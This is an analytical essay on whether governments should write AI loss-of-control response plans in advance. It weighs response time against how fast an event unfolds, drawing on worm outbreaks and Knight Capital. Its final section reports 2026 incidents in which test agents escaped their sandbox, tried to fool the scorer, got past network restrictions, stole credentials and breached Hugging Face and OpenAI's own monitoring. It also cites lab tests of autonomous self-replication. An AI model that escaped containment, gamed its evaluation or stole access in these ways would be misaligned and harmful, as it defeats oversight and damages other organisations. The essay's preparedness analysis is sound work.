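# Response speed as an argument for writing AI loss-of-control plans in advance

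## The argument and its four premises

A loss-of-control plan is a document that a government agrees on before any AI system has escaped human control. It names the officials who may order a response, lists the people they must contact, and describes the technical measures that are ready to use. One argument for writing such a plan is based on speed. Software can act in seconds, without waiting for a person between steps. A government that hasn't planned for this may need much longer just to work out who is in charge, and by then the harm may be irreversible. Officials should therefore settle that question in advance.

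The argument concerns how to respond once an AI system is operating outside human control. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that little work addresses this. Most AI safety research aims at prevention, above all at alignment, the effort to build systems whose goals match what people intend.

### What counts as loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. General-purpose systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can take on many kinds of task. Serious failures can fall outside this definition. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo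 Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) mention a coding system that wiped an entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This doesn't count as loss of control because regaining control was simple. The Safety Report likewise treats the unintended behaviour of present-day systems as a reliability problem, separate from loss of control.

The January 2025 edition of the same report had a vaguer condition, that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left open whether a hard but possible recovery counted. Under the 2026 wording it does count, and these are the cases that matter for planners. Gruetzemacher similarly holds that people need a response plan when they can regain control only with terrible losses, but that a plan is no use when they can't regain it. In that case, the useful work comes earlier,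 in making power systems and networks hard for a runaway AI to take over. Gruetzemacher also describes a short phase in which a capable system has escaped control but still depends on computers and networks that someone can identify. Recovery is possible in that phase but may soon become impossible, which is why speed matters to the case for planning.

Some routes to loss of control are slow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, includes both cases in which people cede control passively and cases in which AI systems work against the people trying to control them. The Safety Report sets the passive cases aside and concentrates on the active ones. The argument from speed applies only weakly to a dependence that builds up over years, because a government would have time to act, though it may lack the will.

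Events also differ in size. Stix and colleagues went through 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. They placed these by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way), and came out with three degrees:

- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion of economic damage. That is the $1 billion at which the US Department of Homeland Security, in 2011, counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation.
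- Bounded loss of control covers events that cause great damage or suffering and are difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control covers harm that is maximal and permanent, such as human extinction.

Planners can use the scheme to decide what to prepare for, namely the bounded cases and any deviation that might grow into one. They can use it for little more than that. Stix and colleagues used a single dollar estimate for both axes, so they did not measure persistence separately, although it is what a responder most needs to know about. Neither axis measures speed, so a bounded event that lasted ten minutes could sit at the same point on their graph as one that lasted ten months.

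### What a contingency plan contains

Governments keep contingency plans for floods, epidemics and cyberattacks, and a loss-of-control plan would be another plan of this kind. *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents*, by Kotila, Hodgson and colleagues, describes how a contingency plan is made. A lead body forms a planning team with people from the main organisations that would respond. The team gathers data, surveys the threats, sets objectives, works out courses of action, drafts the plan, and then evaluates the risks to it. Approval comes midway through the process, and afterwards the organisations test the plan, train and hold exercises with it, record the lessons and keep the text current.

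The courses of action are the part with the least precedent. Gruetzemacher orders them by severity for a system that actively resists control. Authorities would start with closer monitoring and the isolation of particular systems. They would then cut network connections and deny the system computing power. As the most extreme step, they would shut down electricity and production, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Each step needs authorisation from a higher level than the one before it. A plan would attach a trigger to each step, which is a condition fixed in advance that starts it. The plan might also authorise a named official in advance to act once the condition holds.

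### The premises

Put step by step, the argument has four premises.

1. A loss-of-control event may do its irreversible harm sooner than an unprepared government can respond.
2. Much of the government's delay comes from unsettled matters: authority, contacts and technical options.
3. Officials can settle these matters without knowing the details of the event.
4. Settling them costs less than the harm that doing so averts in expectation.

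If all four hold, governments should settle these matters now.

The central text is *The Case for AI Loss of Control Response Planning and an Outline to Get Started*, by Boudreaux, Vermeer, Horton and Kalra, published in 2025 by the American research institution RAND. According to Gruetzemacher, they argue that response planning is urgent and offer a first outline that emphasizes the institutions and governance a response would need. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued earlier, in *Superintelligence* (2014), that if the transition to superhuman AI were fast enough, the outcome would depend on preparations already in place. The idea of preparing in advance has also spread beyond people who work on loss of control. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends contingency planning for AI risk scenarios to speed up policy action, and Stix and colleagues want emergency response plans that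 are easy to carry out.

Two of the RAND authors also took part in an exercise that illustrates the situation the argument is about. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a government response. RAND describes each scenario in the series as presenting an acute crisis for national or economic security. A real committee of this kind would meet after the event had begun and would have to use whatever powers, telephone numbers and technical options existed by then.

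Premise 1, that the harm may come too soon, compares two lengths of time. One is the tempo of the event, the time from its start until nobody can prevent the main harm. The other is the government's response time, the total time it needs to detect the event, establish its cause, decide on a measure and carry it out. Advocates of preparedness sometimes illustrate the comparison by saying that a traditional industrial accident unfolds over hours or days, whereas a failing or misused AI system could spread trouble across connected networks in minutes. But some industrial accidents are over in seconds, and the figure of minutes for AI is a conjecture that isn't based on measurement.

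Published accounts differ on how quickly loss of control could happen, which is a reason for the cautious "may" in Premise 1. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies an accident-analysis method from safety engineering, surveys earlier work and finds descriptions of loss of control ranging from instantaneous to taking years. Gruetzemacher thinks that certain types could occur faster than human decision cycles and could be very hard to detect in time for some containment measures. Other work suggests slower events. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators that organisations could monitor, including scheming, deception and the manipulation of human operators, so that they can agree on a response before critical thresholds are crossed. These indicators are useful only if at least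 some events give warning. Premise 1 holds despite this disagreement, since it requires only that a fast event is a real possibility.

Most of the direct evidence bears on premise 2, that unsettled matters cause much of the delay. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, another RAND report, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that AI companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation and that there were no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They also found no agreement on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, or on the best warning signs. The people who first notice something odd therefore have no rule for whether to call anyone, and would have to decide that while the event continued.

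That shows that the matters are unsettled, but not how much of the response time they account for. According to the same report, detection rests mainly on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers themselves, with limited checking by independent evaluators, and models may behave differently under test than in use. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Settled authority speeds up decisions, a list of contacts helps with finding the cause, and prepared technical measures help with execution, but none of these helps much if the government has not noticed the event. If most of the delay is in detection, a plan for the later steps would save only a little time, and premise 2 would be much weaker than it looks. Somani and colleagues want shared criteria for detection as well as preparation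 for the later steps, with developers writing escalation protocols, rehearsing them regularly and preparing rapid, flexible containment measures.

Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, argues that states should draft agreements before a crisis, because decision-makers will have little time during one and should not negotiate from scratch. It cites the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added the phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. A full draft, led by the United States, had existed for years before it had enough political support, so the parties could then move relatively quickly. Within countries, Chatham House proposes emergency powers that start automatically under defined trigger conditions. These would let governments demand data quickly, temporarily restrict operations and open international channels,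 all under judicial limits and strict transparency.

The Kigali case is good evidence that drafting early saves negotiating time. It is weaker evidence for premise 3, that officials can settle matters without knowing what the event will be, because the negotiators knew exactly which chemicals they were dealing with. The time saved was also months or years of diplomacy, and Chatham House chiefly wants to prepare for governance after a crisis, whereas a runaway AI system might require a response within hours.

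Better support for premise 3 comes from fields where the threat itself is unknown. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), which examines the US federal government's ability to detect and respond to AI-related threats, takes its approach from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic preparedness, where experts prepare without certainty about what will happen or when. The Safety Report similarly says that managing loss of control could require substantial advance preparation despite the uncertainties. Authority and contacts can be settled this way, since the official who may order a data centre to disconnect can be the same person whatever the AI system is doing. Technical options are harder to plan. Gruetzemacher argues that an accident among fast-interacting systems calls for automatic cut-offs, which trip at a threshold and reset quickly, while an AI system that resists control calls for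 deliberate measures that stay in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone. A planner therefore has to know something about the type of event, or write a branch for each type. For agreements between states, Chatham House proposes fixing the scope and functions in advance and making the rest modular, so that the parts can be matched to the crisis.

Premise 4 is that preparation costs less than the harm it can be expected to avert. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a loss-of-control event, *H* the harm it would do, *r* the share of that harm that a plan would avert, and *C* the yearly cost of writing, exercising and updating the plan. The premise holds when *p × r × H* is greater than *C*. Suppose, for illustration, that *C* is $10 million. The least costly of the 12 scenarios that Stix and colleagues priced came to $30 billion, so *p × r* would have to exceed 1 in 3,000. If the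 yearly chance is 1 in 100, the plan would have to avert more than a thirtieth of the harm. At the $1.4 billion threshold for a national-level event, *p × r* would have to exceed about 1 in 140. Stix and colleagues decline to estimate the likelihood of any scenario, so these calculations illustrate the premise but do not prove it.

They also leave out the harm from false activations. A plan makes drastic measures easier to use, so someone may use them when no event justifies it. The right-hand side of the inequality then becomes *C + f × D*, where *f* is the yearly chance of a false activation that would not have happened without the plan and *D* is the damage it does. *D* is close to zero for a list of names and telephone numbers, but enormous for a prepared shutdown of the power supply. Gruetzemacher expects measures at the top of the ladder to affect billions of people by disrupting medical,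 food and water supplies, and considers automatic cut-offs generally unsuitable there because of false positives. Premise 4 is therefore easy to accept for the cheap administrative part of a plan, but open to serious dispute for the most destructive measures. A government could reasonably adopt the administrative part without those measures.

### Two claims the argument does not need

None of the four premises depends on loss of control being likely, although people often hear the case for a plan as a prediction that it is. Some advocates do believe something close to that. Stix and colleagues, for example, think it highly unlikely that society would never face a loss-of-control threat. Likelihood enters the argument only as *p* in the inequality, and *p* can be small when *H* is large. But *p* cannot be negligible, and anyone who thinks it is should reject premise 4.

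Expert opinion on that number varies greatly, as the Safety Report acknowledges. The findings of *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lean towards the sceptics, with only weak plausibility for most components of loss of control. Even so, the paper concludes that the issue is whether the uncertainty is large enough to warrant sustained attention, which is a separate question from how likely a catastrophe is. This is an argument for research, and justifying a plan takes a further step. The paper also argues that clearer concepts and better measurement reduce the risks of both overreaction and inaction, which applies well to planning.

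Governments already list dangers without predicting that they will happen. In a written answer of February 2026, a British minister said that the science and technology ministry's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The minister also wrote that the National Risk Register classes AI as a chronic risk, a category for medium- and long-term challenges. That category fits a gradual growth in dependence on AI better than the fast event described in premise 1.

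It is also a mistake to read a plan as a step towards slowing AI development. Gruetzemacher distinguishes the two, and presents work on making society resilient to such events as politically easier than a pause. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, are even further from supporting a pause. They want Washington to prepare for AI crises whether one is bullish or bearish about the technology, and also to "turbocharge U.S. competitiveness". Supporters of a pause can accept all four premises too, while arguing that a plan is far too little. They may also reasonably fear that politicians will use a plan to make racing ahead look safe. That counts against the plan only if the false comfort would do more harm than the preparation prevents.

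## What speed means, and when preparation changes the outcome

People who say that AI is too fast for governments may mean that software takes each step in a fraction of a second, that copies of a system could reach new machines within the hour, or that AI systems gain new abilities every few months. All three could be true of an event that still left officials a month to think. Whether officials have time to improvise depends on the event's tempo, the time from its start until nobody can prevent its main harm. The other speeds matter only to the extent that they shorten that time.

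### Four speeds

Much of the worry about human oversight concerns the speed of single actions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how advanced AI changes security risks in critical infrastructure, describes a "speed-oversight gap", in which a system that executes decisions at machine speed can outpace the people who monitor and approve them, so for a while it acts unobserved or does things that nobody can reverse. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, a controller who gets feedback too late to react has to act on predictions, and predictions about a complex and fast system may be poor. The same caution applies to plans written in advance, which also rest on predictions.

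A harmful event can unfold slowly even when each of the AI's actions is fast. A program can write a fraudulent invoice in a second, but it may be a week before someone pays it. A harmful sequence takes at least as long as its slowest necessary step, which may be a bank transfer, a delivery of equipment, or a conversation with someone the system has to persuade. The speed of a single action determines how long the event takes only when that action does all the damage, as when a coding system wipes a database. An emergency plan doesn't help at that point, but a backup can restore the data.

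If an AI spreads to new machines, responders have to disable every copy. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, timed this spread in a laboratory test at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and a chain of three successive copies took 2 hours 41 minutes with no human help after the start. These figures are times per copy once a target is at hand, so they don't give a doubling time. The researchers had also supplied the targets and made them easy to hack. On the open internet, few servers have the processors such a model needs, and Air and colleagues think finding suitable ones is probably the main bottleneck.

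Growth in AI abilities is slower still. The same paper cites an estimate from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the length of the tasks these systems can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, or grows eightfold in a year. That is very fast for a technology, but an emergency unfolds much faster. Governments can use this rate to judge how soon they need a plan and how often to revise it, but not to estimate how many hours officials will have to respond. The exception would be a system that greatly improved its own abilities during the event, since that growth would then affect how fast the event unfolded.

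One well-known version of the argument from speed runs several of these together. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a wiki article by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), goes like this:

1. Advancing AI may bring very rapid changes in technology and society.
2. Faster changes leave people less control over what happens, because people need time to make choices that are better than random.
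3. The pace could become so fast that people play almost no part.
4. A future that people aren't involved in choosing is likely to be bad by their standards.

"Speed" could mean four things in the article. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace, new AI systems may arrive faster than earlier technologies did, AI may produce other technologies such as weapons faster, and society may change faster as a result. The last three concern changes over years. The article quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has this longer timescale in mind when he worries about a short gap between the first serious warnings and the arrival of highly capable systems. A short gap is a problem because it leaves less time for research and policy, but a minister who must make a decision within hours faces a different problem.

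So someone could accept the whole AI Impacts argument and still have no reason to expect an emergency that unfolds within hours. It would also be consistent to want a plan for such an emergency while rejecting the argument's last step, perhaps because of a counterargument the article lists, that deliberate steering may never have done much for civilisation.

A more important counterargument here is that AI will probably speed up detection and response as well as the dangers themselves. If monitoring tools improved as quickly as the threat, premise 1 would get no stronger over time. But I doubt the whole response will speed up as much as the threat.

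 Software can shorten detection a great deal, but ministers and lawyers won't reach agreement much faster because of it.

### Response time as a sum

AI Impacts illustrates the argument with a car's stopping distance, which is the sum of its reaction distance and braking distance. Even perfect brakes don't help a driver who has no time to react. At 30 metres per second, a driver who needs one second to react travels 30 metres before braking begins.

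A government's response time divides up in a similar way:

*response time = detection + attribution + decision + execution*

Attribution here means establishing what the cause is and whose system is involved. The first three terms correspond to the driver's reaction, and the last to the brakes.

A plan mainly shortens the decision and part of the execution. Drafting the order, finding the right operator and arranging access can all happen beforehand, but disconnecting several thousand machines takes just as long with a plan as without one. A plan does little to speed up attribution, and it doesn't speed up detection unless it also covers monitoring.

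There is some reason to expect the decision to be slow without preparation. Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents*, compared cyber incidents with natural disasters, terrorist attacks and health emergencies. Major cyber incidents tend to come with little warning and look much like minor ones at first, so responders find it hard to judge how strong the first intervention should be. Hodgson and colleagues suggest that governments and companies agree in advance on how to decide when an incident is serious enough to activate their joint plans. Responders would then not have to argue about how much certainty they need, though they would still face the uncertainty itself.

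The formula is a simplification. It overstates the response time when responders can skip a step or do two at once. They may be able to disconnect a system before they know why it is misbehaving, and Gruetzemacher wants the response to work even when detection and verification work poorly. The formula also understates the effect of delay when a system is spreading, because late detection leaves more machines to disconnect, so execution takes longer too. The comparison with a car doesn't hold in this case, because a car's braking distance at a given speed is the same whenever the driver presses the pedal.

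### Three ranges

Preparation changes the outcome only if the tempo lies between two response times:

*response time with a plan < tempo < response time without a plan*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a plan cuts the response time from 12 hours to 2.

| Step | Without a plan | With a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Attribution | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Decision | 8 hours | 15 minutes |
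| Execution | 3 hours | 45 minutes |
| Total | 12 hours | 2 hours |

If the main harm can no longer be prevented after 20 minutes, this government acts too late with or without the plan. Better planning could lower the 2-hour limit, but not below the time people need to read a message, understand it and give an order. For faster events, the only measures that help are those taken beforehand and those that need no human decision at the time, such as automatic cut-offs.

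If the main harm becomes irreversible after 6 hours, having a plan determines whether the government can prevent it. If it takes 3 weeks, the government can improvise, so a plan might make the response cheaper or less chaotic but would not determine whether the government prevents the harm.

The argument from speed therefore applies to fewer events than it seems to. Past a certain point, evidence that AI is faster weakens the case for a plan that relies on human decisions. The case is strongest for events of intermediate speed, and only measured timelines, such as those of the AI incidents of 2026, can show how common these events are. The range of speeds at which a plan would help is also wider for some governments than for others. A country with a well-practised cyber emergency centre may already respond in 3 hours without an AI loss-of-control plan, and would gain much less from writing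 one.

### What ten hours are worth

In most events the harm grows over time, with no single moment at which everything is lost, so the value of a faster response depends on how quickly the harm grows. If a system starts as one copy and the number of copies doubles every 30 minutes, there will be 16 copies after 2 hours, which a small team could deal with. After 12 hours there would be about 17 million. There may not be that many suitable machines in the world, so the number of copies may have reached a limit before then.

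If the number of copies doubles in time *d* and has no ceiling, saving a time *s* reduces it by a factor of 2^(*s/d*). With a doubling time of 30 minutes, the 10 hours saved reduce the number of copies by a factor of about a million. With a doubling time of one day, the factor is about 1.3. With a doubling time of one month, the difference is about 1 per cent, and it hardly matters whether the officials had a plan.

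That last result depends on the delay being only 10 hours. If the number of copies doubled daily, a government that lost 10 days to a dispute over authority would face about 1,000 times as many. Whether an event is slow enough for an improvised response therefore depends on how much delay improvising causes.

If the number of machines is capped at 10,000, the system reaches the cap after about 6 hours 40 minutes, assuming it grows at the full rate until then. In reality, growth would slow as free machines became scarce. As in the table above, the steps after detection take an hour and a half with the plan and eleven and a half hours without it, and only the detection time varies.

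| Time until detection | Copies when stopped, with a plan | Copies when stopped, without a plan |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 16 | 10,000 |
| 2½ hours | 256 | 10,000 |
| 4½ hours | 4,096 | 10,000 |
| 7 hours | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In the bottom row, the system has reached every available machine before anyone notices it, so the faster decision does nothing to limit its spread. The benefit already disappears once detection takes a little over 5 hours, because the remaining steps take another hour and a half. Someone choosing whether to fund better monitoring or a better plan should check where their own detection time falls in a table like this one.

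Air and colleagues compare their figure of 30 to 60 minutes per copy with the median of 10 days that enterprises take to detect an intrusion, according to the security company Mandiant. If both numbers held and each copy made more copies, the number of copies would reach any plausible ceiling long before a minister heard about it. The comparison is rough, since a self-copying model leaves traces that many intruders don't, such as very large file transfers and heavy processor use. But this activity is routine in the data centres where such a model would probably try to run.

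However, harm can keep growing after the number of copies reaches its ceiling. If each copy does damage every hour it runs, stopping 10,000 of them 10 hours earlier avoids 100,000 machine-hours of damage. A plan can therefore still be useful after the spread is complete, provided the damage builds up over time.

### Slammer and Code Red

Two computer worms from the early 2000s provide real figures for the fast and middle ranges of speed, though neither involved AI. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help.

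The Slammer worm began spreading on 25 January 2003 among computers running Microsoft database software. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated from network monitors that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. At that rate, one infected machine would become 75,000, roughly the number they counted, in under two and a half minutes. The worm took about 10 minutes to reach 90 per cent of vulnerable machines because, after 3 minutes, its own traffic was clogging the networks it spread through. Its code did nothing except copy itself to other machines, but the resulting congestion led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

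Many sites were filtering out the worm's traffic within an hour, which is quick by ordinary standards. Conditions for filtering were ideal, because the traffic was easy to recognise and used a channel that few critical services needed. The filters relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, because the worm had infected almost every susceptible machine long before the first filter was in place. A plan that cut the hour to 20 minutes would have shortened the congestion by 40 minutes, but practically the same number of machines would have been infected.

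In a later article, *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) concluded that system administrators had no conceivable way to respond to threats of this speed, and that defences had to be automatic. They added that if the worm had stopped after 10 minutes and lain dormant, people would probably have needed hours or days just to identify the attack. Machines were not vulnerable if their owners had taken the more mundane precaution of installing a patch that Microsoft had released for the weakness the previous year.

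The Code Red worm of July 2001 was much slower. The number of infected machines doubled about every 37 minutes, close to the rate of the invented system above, and reached almost 360,000 in 14 hours. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated how quickly defenders would have to act against this type of worm. They defined reaction time as the time needed to detect the activity, notify everyone taking part and activate the countermeasure, and did not include time for attribution.

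In the simulation, filters that recognised the worm's content kept infections below 1 per cent of vulnerable machines if defenders reacted within 2 hours. Without any defence, the simulated worm had infected 55 per cent on average after 4 hours. During the real outbreak, administrators could not routinely intervene in less than 24 hours. In this middle-range case, people could in principle have acted within 2 hours but took a day or more, and most of the damage happened in between.

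The simulations also show that the deadline depends on the measure, which the simple inequality leaves out. Defenders who blocked the addresses of infected machines one by one had only 20 minutes, because every new infection needed a new entry on the blocklist. Defenders who chose content filtering beforehand had six times as long.

Speed also achieves little without wide coverage. The 2-hour figure assumes that everyone takes part. Filters at only the 40 largest internet providers still held infections below 5 per cent when the reaction came within 2 hours, which suggests that a list of 40 contacts would be very useful. But against a worm that probed for targets 10 times as fast, even the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18 per cent, however quickly they reacted. They covered 99.7 per cent of the paths between networks, and the worm spread through the rest.

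### Knight Capital

The fault at Knight Capital, an American share broker, lay in the company's own software, whereas the worms had spread across machines belonging to thousands of different owners. Knight's staff were also at their desks when it happened. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing system sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the market, described the events in an October 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

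The cause was a small error by a technician, who had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Orders meant for the new code set off a disused function on that server, which kept sending orders to the market without recording that they had already been filled.

Knight could have detected the error early. According to the order, an internal system sent 97 automatic e-mails that pointed to the error, starting at about 8:01 in the morning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in one account. The account collected positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where these came from, and this delayed the response.

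Knight had no procedures to guide its staff in a serious incident, and relied mainly on its technology team to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt at a fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse by activating the old function on those servers too.

Lack of time makes responses worse as well as late, and the formula for response time leaves out this drop in quality. AI Impacts' comparison to the video game Tetris illustrates this better than its comparison to a car. As the pieces fall faster, the player's moves get worse before the player finally loses. An improvised measure may similarly arrive in time and still do harm, which is another reason to think about measures beforehand.

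The SEC found that Knight should have told its technology staff clearly when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. With such a rule, staff could have disconnected the router without first spending time finding which server was at fault. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If it had grown evenly, which the SEC's order doesn't establish, disconnecting after 10 minutes would have saved around $350 million. An automatic stop could have acted even sooner, but Knight had not linked the account's $2 million limit to anything that would halt the orders.

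Knight did have written procedures for reviewing its market controls, but some were incomplete, and its staff disagreed about what they required. After an earlier error in October 2011, which cost nearly $7.5 million, it made changes to stop that particular problem from recurring but did not review its controls more broadly. A plan shortens a decision only if it covers the decision people will face and they know what it requires.

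Forty-five minutes was in the middle range for Knight's own staff, who were watching the positions grow and could disconnect their own system. A regulator would first have had to notice the strange trading, find out which broker was behind it and reach someone there with the authority to stop it. Forty-five minutes could easily have been too short for any human decision by that regulator, with or without a plan.

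## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about tempo

Several times in 2026, AI agents broke out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The companies involved later published dates and sometimes hours, so outsiders can work out how long parts of the response took.

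None of these events was a loss of control in the full sense. The companies stopped the agents by ending test runs, cancelling credentials and rebuilding servers, which took a lot of work but was far from "extremely costly or impossible". The events still provide evidence about two of the premises: that harm may arrive before an unprepared government can respond, and that unsettled questions cause much of the delay.

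### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, but meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat.

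OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the agents' messages and reasoning over six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

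Most of the times below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August. They are in UTC.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to agents probing its research network. On-call staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July, 19:50 | After an outage, responders open a security incident. They find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal server, and rebuild it overnight. |
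| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations. |
| 8 July, 00:06 | An agent gets past the new restrictions and reaches the public internet. |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Agents find working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and share them. |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server gives an agent internal data. |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. |
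| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. |
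| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were probably responsible, and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly. |

The agents acted at machine speed, but the event lasted days because they had to find credentials, try approaches that failed and coordinate with one another. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, of which 7,677 fell on 11 July, an average of one every 11 seconds. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation under the same title, notes that the agents developed a universal cheat for the test within 4 hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it.

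The tempo of the attack depends on when one starts counting. After reaching the public internet, the agents took more than three and a half days to start running commands on Hugging Face's servers. They then took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Someone who noticed the first internet connection would have had about four days to prevent that access, while someone who noticed only when the agents began running commands at Hugging Face would have had until about five o'clock on Sunday morning.

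Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing whose it was. noze puts the last recorded action at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, 46 hours after the agents' first commands. Much of that time probably passed before Hugging Face detected the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published that Thursday, dates the detection to "earlier this week", and the agents had spread through its systems over the weekend. The company did not give the time of its first alarm. It later changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

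By Monday the attack was already fading. A large share of the agents' runs had ended at the same moment early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The investigators don't know why, so it isn't clear how much further the agents would have got if Hugging Face had taken another day.

The damage was limited. According to the later Hugging Face account quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected to the tests. Containment came too late to stop the agents from taking production credentials and private source code, but it prevented whatever they might have done next.

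### Plans, contacts and improvisation

OpenAI already had an incident plan, the AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Since the attack, it has been adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour that will define which signs require escalation, which teams must take part, and who may decide to pause or end an activity. The company is therefore settling some of the matters in premise 2, which its existing plan had left too vague.

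The vagueness had mattered before the attack began. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, staff detected suspicious activity and traced it to the right evaluation, as the table shows, but decided to let the run continue. After the outage in July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that agents were communicating with one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to notice or act on several warnings. Staff had plenty of time in June, so a faster decision would not have helped, but a rule about when to stop a run might have.

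On 19 July, responders had much less time. Five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the runs, while the agents kept gaining access to OpenAI's own systems. At 14:43 the agents were reading hundreds of stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool OpenAI relied on for its alerts. By 15:59 they controlled one of the underlying machines.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule that would probably have required an earlier stop. When its monitoring flags something serious, the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. It expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm. The rule would have called for a pause at about 13:00 in response to the 12:03 alert, well before the secrets were stolen. This is the best evidence from the incident that a trigger agreed in advance can work better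 than an improvised decision.

However, staff connected the alert to ExploitGym only later, so at 13:00 they might not have known which runs to stop. Stopping everything would have been far more expensive, and the alert could have been a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. But it made that estimate after studying the attack in detail, and the monitoring may do less well against an unfamiliar attack.

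OpenAI was still shutting down models after the first stop. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models chiefly responsible. It ended training and use of the main model on 25 July, then found and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July, ten days after the alert. OpenAI owned the models and had every reason to cooperate. A government ordering the same shutdown, however quickly, would have depended on the company's ability to find every copy.

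Hugging Face had to improvise too. It discovered the attack with the help of a language model that sorted its security alerts. But when its staff tried to analyse the attackers' log with leading commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what they said would usually take days. Hugging Face advises other defenders to vet such a model and have it ready before an attack. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defence. Arranging that access earlier would not have required any knowledge of this particular attack, which slightly supports premise 3.

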